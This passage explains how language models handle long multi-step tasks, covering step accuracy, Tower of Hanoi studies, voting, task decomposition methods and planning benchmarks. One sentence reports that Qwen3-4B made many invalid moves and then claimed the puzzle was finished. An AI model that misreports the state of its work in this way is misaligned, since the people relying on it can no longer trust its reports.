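Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly in a single call at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, Qwen3 32B, Gemma3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed beyond six words. Reasoning models managed far more. The last column below gives the step accuracy that the formula implies for each result if errors were independent.

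| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

For GPT-5, *p* raised to the power 2,176 equals 0.8, so *p* is about 0.9999, or one error in nearly 10,000 steps. GPT-5's implied step accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long.

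These percentages don't directly measure single steps, because a reasoning model can raise the figure by fixing a slip before answering or by adding the numbers in groups. Addition can in principle be done in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are believed to be harder to parallelize. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices, and with it they could multiply many more.

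### Steps that are not equally hard

All the models in that table are from 2025, and later experiments have used different tasks. Several of these experiments show that constant accuracy per step poorly describes how models fail.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other reasoning models on two puzzles, with the best strategy written into the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checkers Jumping starts with *n* red pieces and *n* blue pieces in a row, with one gap between the two colors. The player swaps the colors by sliding pieces into the gap or jumping them over a piece of the other color, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

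In one version, each call received only the current position and returned one move and the new position. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 solved 36% of Checkers Jumping puzzles with 14 pieces a side, which take 224 moves, but none with 13 a side, which take 195. Its errors were concentrated on a few positions where it was wrong more than half the time, and it made almost no mistakes elsewhere. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, the shorter puzzle would have been easier. Different models had trouble with different positions. On the Tower of Hanoi, error rates stayed low throughout.

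Average accuracy can hide a step like this. Suppose a model does 199 steps of a 200-step plan perfectly but gets the other one right only 10% of the time. Its average step accuracy is 99.55%, and the formula would predict a success rate of 41%, but the true rate is 10%. Calling the model several times and taking a vote doesn't help if it keeps making the same mistake.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a longer procedure, in which the open model gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a standard method for turning a text into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model called them in the prescribed order and copied four large numbers from one call to the next. On the provider where the model worked best, it got 21 of 34 completed runs (62%) exactly right. By the formula, this implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per step, whereas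 99% per step would give a success rate of only 14%.

That rate leaves out 71 runs that never produced an answer. Some were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted, but others got stuck in loops or stopped early. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls. The success rate across all 105 runs is 20%. Self-prompting can therefore fail because the model doesn't continue, as well as because it makes a wrong step.

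The failures weren't independent either. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, and none of the successful runs did. Success depended most on whether the scaffold kept the model's reasoning from earlier calls, and the success rate collapsed without it. When Pai and Xian kept the same reasoning but moved it from its separate channel into the model's visible replies, the model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. On the running-total task, the Qwen3 thinking models avoided self-conditioning even with their earlier reasoning removed, but Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step stopped reasoning that way once their earlier reasoning was removed. So there is no single rule for how much of the record to keep.

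Performance also falls with length for stronger models on a different kind of task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which each stage in a chain of events has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored roughly a fifth as high with 13 stages as they did on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in the Codex scaffold. The models also have to design the chain of events, so these tasks don't measure execution alone, but the results suggest that the scaffold still makes a large difference to how far a strong model gets.

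### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic weakness. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without tools, and a simulator checked every move.

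Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to produce less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

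Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. A later version of the paper reports the same result for Checkers Jumping. The researchers saw this as a further limitation, since following a method should take much less work than finding one. But if supplying the plan makes no difference, the lack of a plan probably didn't cause the failure.

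#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days and blamed the design of the experiments. The language model Claude Opus wrote most of it, and timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying he intended it as satire. Some of its objections were still correct.

Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had received zero on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

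The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen quoted a model that had stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution to avoid making its answer too long. A limit of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) leaves room for 12 disks, or 4,095 moves, at about ten tokens per move. Yet most models collapsed before nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop too early.

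That may explain some failures, but many answers contained an illegal move long before the end. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. Its answer contained an illegal move at step 23, followed by 40 more invalid steps, and ended at step 63 with a claim that the puzzle was finished.

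Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result suggests that the models knew the method but couldn't carry it out step by step. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and its solution was almost certainly in their training data, so the result doesn't show that they could have worked out the method themselves.

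#### Whether small errors explain the collapse

Sinha and colleagues take the long stretches of correct moves as evidence that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out. This isn't conclusive, since the opening moves for ten disks also solve smaller towers, and a model may have memorized those solutions. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) labeled the disks in random order, which ruled out simple recall, and gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still collapsed in the same sort of way.

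Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in the model's attention (the mechanism that picks out relevant parts of the text) build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong output. A constant error rate didn't fit their data well, but a formula based on this idea did for most of their eight tasks. It has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* simplifies to

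1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)).

The table compares this curve with a constant error rate. In both cases, the hypothetical model has a 50% chance of getting 100 moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Success with constant step accuracy | Success with accumulating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 65% | 83% |
| 7 | 127 | 41% | 35% |
| 8 | 255 | 17% | 10% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

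Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so either kind of error makes accuracy fall steeply over a few disks, even if the model's ability to plan doesn't change. The accumulating-error curve is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues observed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. But a good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

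Execution errors therefore account for most of the Tower of Hanoi results, and the experiment with the supplied method supports the same conclusion for Checkers Jumping. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, which neither curve predicts. The buildup of errors also doesn't explain why the models' reasoning got shorter as the puzzles got harder.

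River Crossing is the best evidence in the paper for a failure of planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may not have had a solution to recall. The model also has to check who is with whom on both banks and in the boat at each crossing, which makes a single step harder. Shojaee and colleagues didn't give the models the solution for this puzzle, so we can't tell from their results whether the models chose a bad plan or misjudged a step.

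## Breaking a goal into sub-prompts

A self-prompting loop can give each model call a smaller job by splitting the goal into subgoals, which are intermediate results treated as separate tasks. If a person has already found a good split, the model may not need to plan at all, because each call only has to do one small job correctly. But choosing the subgoals can be as hard as planning the whole task if the model has to do it itself and the subgoals affect one another.

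### Subgoals that undo each other

The three-block problem from earlier shows how the pieces of a goal can interfere with each other. C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who used it to show a weakness in the planning programs of the early 1970s.

The obvious split has two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Suppose the loop finishes one before it starts the other.

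- If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. It then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it notices the damage and repairs it, it reaches the goal after ten actions.
- If it starts with "B on C", it needs only two actions, but now both B and C are on top of A. To put A on B, it has to take the tower apart, which undoes "B on C". Repairing one subgoal at a time, it reaches the goal after fourteen actions.

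The six-action plan given earlier interleaves the two subgoals. It starts by moving C to the table and ends by stacking A on B. Both steps serve "A on B", but B has to be put on C between them. A loop that completes one subgoal before starting the other can't produce this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with.

A different split avoids the problem: "C on the table", then "B on C", then "A on B". Each subgoal takes two actions and leaves the earlier ones intact, so a model that received them one at a time could solve the puzzle without looking ahead. But whoever wrote the list had already done all the planning the puzzle requires, which is to see that C must move first and that B must be on C before A goes on B.

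Separate prompts can make interference harder to avoid. In the stack of frames described earlier, which *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also uses, each call receives only its own sub-question. A call given only "put A on B" lacks the information that B still has to go on C, so the caller has to predict the conflict and include it in the prompt.

### A million moves, one per call

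In some tasks a person can find a good split once and use it for every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When Shojaee and colleagues had models write out the whole solution in one call, most failed before reaching nine disks.

Meyerson and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold put both into the next prompt.

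With one call for each of the 1,048,575 moves, even 99.9% accuracy per move would produce about a thousand errors. The scaffold therefore collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers in the wrong format and answers longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were usually a sign of confused reasoning. The system made every move without an error, using more than three million calls.

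#### Why a small lead is enough

Let *p* be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume pessimistically that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead.

Suppose the right answer wins with *j* + *k* votes against *j*. A particular sequence of votes with this result has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Now swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, and the probability is *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever *j* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image, so the overall odds in its favor are also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1. As a probability, this is

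P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The chance of finishing the whole task without an error is this per-step chance of success raised to the power of the number of steps, as with *p*ᵗ for single calls. When *p* is 0.99, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so adding one vote to the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of no errors |
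|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

With 99% accuracy, a lead of three would probably fail, because the system would make about one error on average. A lead of four would probably succeed. Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three because their model made errors on only about one in 1,000 answers of normal length. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of no errors.

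Voting depends on small steps. If each call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so correct votes would hardly ever accumulate. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

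Voting can even make repeated mistakes more likely, like those on certain Checkers Jumping positions. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move to 23%. In the Hanoi run, the right answer to one move won only after 18 votes, because some answers mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

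#### What people supplied

People decided that each step would be one move, wrote the procedure for choosing it, and set the number of steps. Each call only had to apply a two-part rule to the position it received, without considering even the next move. Meyerson and colleagues designed the experiment this way to test execution separately from what they call insight. They note that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, and that a program could solve the puzzle directly.

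The result is strong evidence that a loop can carry out a very long plan with a model that does no planning, but it provides no evidence that the model could divide up an unfamiliar goal. Meyerson and colleagues say that how widely their method applies depends on whether there are important problems that nobody can split into such small steps, or that would take too much computation to split.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini made the split itself. In some calls, the model proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers. In others, it voted on the proposals. The loop then split each part again, down to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, it solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This required some planning, but multiplication is a favorable case because there are standard ways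 to break it up and working out one part never undoes another.

### Splitting only when a step fails

A loop can also put off splitting until it knows that a task is too hard for one attempt. This is the idea behind *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model as an executor and the same or another model as a planner:

```
solve(task, depth)
    if executor(task) reports success: return success
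    if depth = limit: return failure
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)     # usually three to five subtasks
    call solve(subtask, depth + 1) on them, as logic requires
    return whether the results satisfy logic
```

The planner joins subtasks with AND if all of them have to succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough. For example, putting a clean mug on a desk might require finding a mug, cleaning it AND placing it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner might split that subtask into looking on the countertop OR looking in the cabinet. The planner doesn't have to predict that finding the mug will be the difficult part.

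Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on household chores (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated site (WebShop) and crafting Minecraft items in a text game (TextCraft). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Task set | One action at a time | Fixed plan, then execution | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 43.3 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| WebShop | 32.0 | 17.0 | 44.0 |
| TextCraft | 19.0 | 27.0 | 52.0 |

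The model is old, but the comparison is still useful because all three methods used the same executor. On the shopping site, a fixed plan did worse than no separate plan because one impossible subtask could ruin the attempt. Splitting subtasks again helped most clearly in TextCraft, where an ingredient may have to be crafted from others. For recipes three levels deep, success rose from 1.8% when the model chose one action at a time to 38.7% with ADaPT.

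A better planner can also help a weaker executor. On a set of ALFWorld practice tasks, LLaMA-2-70B completed 20.4% alone and 43.3% when GPT-3.5 split the tasks for it. GPT-3.5 completed 58.3% when it both split and executed the tasks, so the executor's quality still mattered.

Splitting everything as finely as possible isn't always best. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that elaborate splits can give a step instructions that don't match what it needs when the loop reaches it. ADaPT limits this risk by trying each task whole first.

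The model still has to write a short plan at each level and judge whether each subtask has succeeded. Prasad and colleagues found that these judgments closely matched the actual results in their tasks. But correct judgments about subtasks don't guarantee that the whole goal is met if the subtasks interfere with each other. In the Sussman anomaly, suppose the planner returns "A on B AND B on C". The first subtask puts A on B, and the second takes A off again to put B on C. Each subtask was correctly judged successful when it finished, so the loop returns success even though A is on the table.

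### Keeping the rest of the plan in view

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, tried to keep subtasks consistent with the larger plan by using one running record for every level. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete, ordered list of subtasks.
2. The scaffold takes the first item. If it is an action, the scaffold runs it. Otherwise, the model splits it in the same way.
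3. When the item is finished, whether or not it succeeded, the scaffold puts the rest of the parent list back into the prompt with the latest observation. The model revises the list, and the loop returns to step 2.

The model writes whole plans but commits to only one item at a time. It is given the remaining plan again just before each decision, so an early goal doesn't get lost in a long record.

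The main test was Robotouille, a cooking simulator whose recipes take from 10 to 82 actions. Every action finishes immediately in the synchronous version, but in the asynchronous version some actions, such as cooking, take time, and the loop can take other actions while it waits. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on ten recipes in each version, with ten attempts per recipe.

| Version | One action at a time | ADaPT | ReCAP |
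|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 38% | 40% | 70% |
| Asynchronous | 24% | 14% | 53% |

ADaPT did about as well as choosing one action at a time in the synchronous version but worse in the asynchronous one, where work on different subgoals has to overlap. The Sussman anomaly would lead us to expect this from a method that handles subgoals separately. But the evidence is limited because the asynchronous recipes were also longer and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt ADaPT to the simulator themselves.

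In one common failure, a lettuce was on the cutting board, and the loop that chose one action at a time kept stacking an onion on the lettuce and taking it off again. ReCAP returned to the higher-level plan, moved the lettuce to an empty table and then cut the onion.

ReCAP's success on a long task depended heavily on how many levels of subtasks it could use. On a burger recipe that takes at least 23 actions, it succeeded in 80% of runs with no depth limit, 60% with at most four levels, 10% with three, and none with two. With too few levels, the model had to choose actions directly from subtasks that were still too broad. ReCAP helped less on short tasks. It raised GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld from 84% to 91%, at about three times the cost, and made no difference on a set of fact-checking questions.

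#### A floor for small models

ReCAP helped larger models but not the smallest. These are average success rates on three of the synchronous recipes:

| Model | One action at a time | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 57% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% |

The result for the 14-billion-parameter model comes from a Stanford course report by Zhang, Chen and Xu, also called *ReCAP*. They write that every open model of that size or smaller failed every task, although they give figures only for Qwen2.5-14B. Most failures began in the high-level plan, where the small models put steps in an impossible order, left out required details, or copied irrelevant parts of the prompt's example. ReCAP can revise a flawed plan, but the model must be able to write one that is roughly workable.

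Zhang, Chen and Xu then used 1,500 comparisons to train Qwen2.5-14B to prefer GPT-4o's opening plans to its own. They trained only on these opening turns and left the rest of the loop unchanged. Success rose from 0% to 20%, which suggests that poor planning had been limiting the model. But the training plans came from the same set of recipes as the test, so the model may have learned plans for those dishes instead of a general ability to split tasks. Some of the errors were also in formatting rather than planning. The threshold of 14 billion parameters applies to one generation of models in one simulator.

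### Calls on parts of a long input

A long document is easier to split, because a loop can often process its parts separately. *Recursive Language Models* uses a programming session in which the scaffold stores the input as a variable and shows the model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the input, cut it into pieces, send questions about the pieces to other calls and combine the answers. The loop ends when the code stores a final answer.

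Suppose the input is a list of thousands of questions, and the task is to find the most common type. The model can write a short program that uses a separate model call to label each question, then counts the labels. This plan has the same few steps whether there are a hundred questions or a million, and labeling one question doesn't affect the labels of the others.

The benefits were largest on a harder version of this task, in which the model must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition. Scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both missing and incorrect pairs.

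| Setup | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no further calls | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One level of further calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with each added level of recursion, while Qwen3-Coder did best with one level. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and with more levels those errors spread to the calls below. Deeper recursion therefore helps only if the model can run each level reliably.

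#### With and without help in splitting

The same method gives unusually direct evidence about how much the split matters. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. They ran the model alone, in the recursive loop, and in the loop with human-written hints on how to break up the problems. The table shows the percentage solved in each case.

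| Subject | Model alone | Loop, model's own split | Loop with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the loop helped a lot even without hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics and computer science, it made the model do much worse until people supplied those hints. The model then drew up a graph of the subproblems and solved them in order with separate calls. So it could solve many of the pieces but had not found a useful way to organize them. The scores don't show whether it had split the problems badly or had not split them at all.

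On the question-labeling task, too, GPT-5 did better overall when its first split was good, though it often recovered from a bad one. Showing it examples of earlier runs improved both its first split and its score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, also improved after training on 1,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder on other tasks, with a median gain of 28% across four sets of long-input tasks. A model can learn to split inputs like these from fairly few examples, perhaps because the same patterns work so often.

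### Means-ends analysis

Means-ends analysis derives subgoals from whatever prevents the next useful action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced it in the General Problem Solver, an early AI program. The method compares the current state with the goal, picks one difference, and chooses an action that would reduce it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats until an action is possible now.

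In the three-block problem, one difference between the current state and the goal is that A isn't on B. Stacking A on B would fix this, but C is in the way, so the new subgoal is to clear A. The model doesn't have to think of this subgoal in advance, because it follows from the obstacle. Once C is on the table, both "A on B" and "B on C" are still missing. The method doesn't determine which to work on first, so this choice is the main planning left to the model. If the model picks "A on B", it has to undo that step later to put B on C.

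*Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) turns the method into a prompt called MEDAKA. The model splits the goal into subgoals within one call and writes out the complete state after every action. The test problems involve pouring liquids between vessels to produce given mixtures. Because the model can pour any amount, it can't list every possible action, so it treats an unknown amount as a subgoal to calculate.

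The subgoals in these problems can also interfere with each other. Suppose vessel X contains 80% water and 20% alcohol, vessel Y contains 40% water and 60% alcohol, and the goal is 4 liters with equal parts of each. Pouring 2.5 liters from X supplies the required 2 liters of water but too little alcohol, and adding any of Y to supply the rest would add too much water. The model has to work out both amounts together, which gives 1 liter from X and 3 from Y.

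Li and Kingsford found this kind of mistake when models used other prompts. In one case, the first liquid made up 36.7% of the mixture, as required, but the second made up 40.0% instead of 26.7%. The individual calculations were correct, but the model had treated the liquids one at a time.

On 189 problems, MEDAKA raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77.8% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 94.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 65.6% to 82.0%. GPT-5.4 rose from 74.3% to 78.5%, but a prompt based on searching and backtracking did just as well. The hardest problems required the liquids to pass through an intermediate vessel, so the model also had to choose what to mix there. On these, Claude rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, while the three open models hardly improved or got slightly worse. A model still needed the ability to derive the missing amounts when prompted to do so.

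Splitting accounted for only part of the improvement. Claude still solved 91.0% of the problems without the instructions for recursive splitting, and 90.5% without those for tracking the state and doing the calculations. Keeping an accurate record of the vessels therefore helped about as much as dividing the goal. Li and Kingsford switched off the models' thinking modes, so reasoning models may gain less from being told to work this way.

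## Finding a valid plan from start to goal

If nobody supplies a plan or a good way to split the goal, the model has to find the whole sequence of actions itself. Formal planning problems test this directly, because a program can check every plan. Until late 2024, language models solved only the easiest of these problems. In a 2026 comparison, the best model solved more problems from a hard new set than any of three leading classical planners did. But other tests, mostly of smaller models, suggest that planning draws on at least two abilities, one of which improves much more than the other as models grow.

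### The early failures

PlanBench's main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. Its creators have used it since 2022 to retest each generation of models. They also made a second set, Mystery Blocksworld, by disguising the names of the actions and facts. "Unstack C from A" might become "vrik q3 t8", with the same preconditions and effects, so the same six actions, renamed, still solve the three-block problem. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names, but a language model may depend on what it has read about stacking blocks.

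*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared OpenAI's first large reasoning models (LRMs), released a week earlier, with older models. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Solver | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
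| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (a classical planner) | 600 | 600 |

The older models solved up to 63% of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones, although the two sets have the same structure. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. It could translate well and solve about a third of the plain problems, but it couldn't reliably translate a problem and then solve it.

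The reasoning model o1-preview did much better than earlier models, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the disguised set was in the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues made another with random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of it. The model did much worse on larger problems, even with plain names. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, and most of the ones it solved took fewer than 28 actions. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved each of the small problems in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

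Results were still patchy in early 2025. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from older planning competitions. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, each solved 63.4%. The models did fairly well at stacking blocks and running an elevator, but all of them struggled to plan for a robot bartender that needs clean, empty glasses and a household robot that has to move objects blocking its way. Some models without reasoning training also did well on the elevator problems, so Goebel and Zips suspected that similar problems had appeared in the training data.

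### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

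Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a planner that researchers often use as a baseline. Of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The next table breaks the results down by domain and gives the scores on a version of the problems with random strings as names.

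| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
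| Sokoban: push boxes onto goals | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains together, it solved 25 fewer. A different choice of domains could have put the classical planners ahead, but Gemini's improvement over earlier language models is much too large to depend on that choice. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain could have solved 253 problems.

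Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Childsnack, for example, the planner must make a suitable sandwich for each child and take it to the right table.

#### Long plans and short ones

Some of the valid plans ran to hundreds of actions, and GPT-5 solved one elevator problem with a plan of 1,729. Carrying out that many steps correctly is impressive, because a model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would get all of them right only 18% of the time.

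Finding a valid elevator plan is weaker evidence of foresight. An elevator can carry its passengers one at a time, with at most four actions for each: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination, and let the passenger out. The largest problem had 470 passengers, so this method would need at most 1,880 actions. Like putting every block on the table first, it wastes actions but requires almost no looking ahead.

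Any valid plan counted as a solution, however long it was. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Plan length matters for a self-prompting loop when each action takes time or costs money.

Some domains are also hard for reasons other than plan length. The longest plan that LAMA found for Floortile had only 62 actions, yet GPT-5 solved just 10 of the 45 problems. The robots can't move freely, and a tile painted too early can block the way to another, so the order of the actions matters more than their number.

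#### What the models recognized

Replacing meaningful names with random ones hurt some models much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the problems it had solved with meaningful names, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of the problems it had solved. Meaningful names still help, but the strongest model could do most of its planning without them.

A model might recognize a disguised domain and use prior knowledge of it. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this by reading Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. The model regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

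Gemini's total fell by seven problems both in the four domains it didn't recognize, from 141 to 134, and in the four it did, from 104 to 97. If recognition explained the good results, the total should have fallen more in the unrecognized domains. The equal losses are good evidence against simple recall of a named domain, although a model can use a familiar method without naming the problem it comes from.

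#### The price of a plan

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved problems within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Classical planners usually fail by running out of time or memory, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished. A loop that uses a language model as its planner therefore needs an external verifier or some other way to detect invalid plans.

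### A comparison with a five-minute limit

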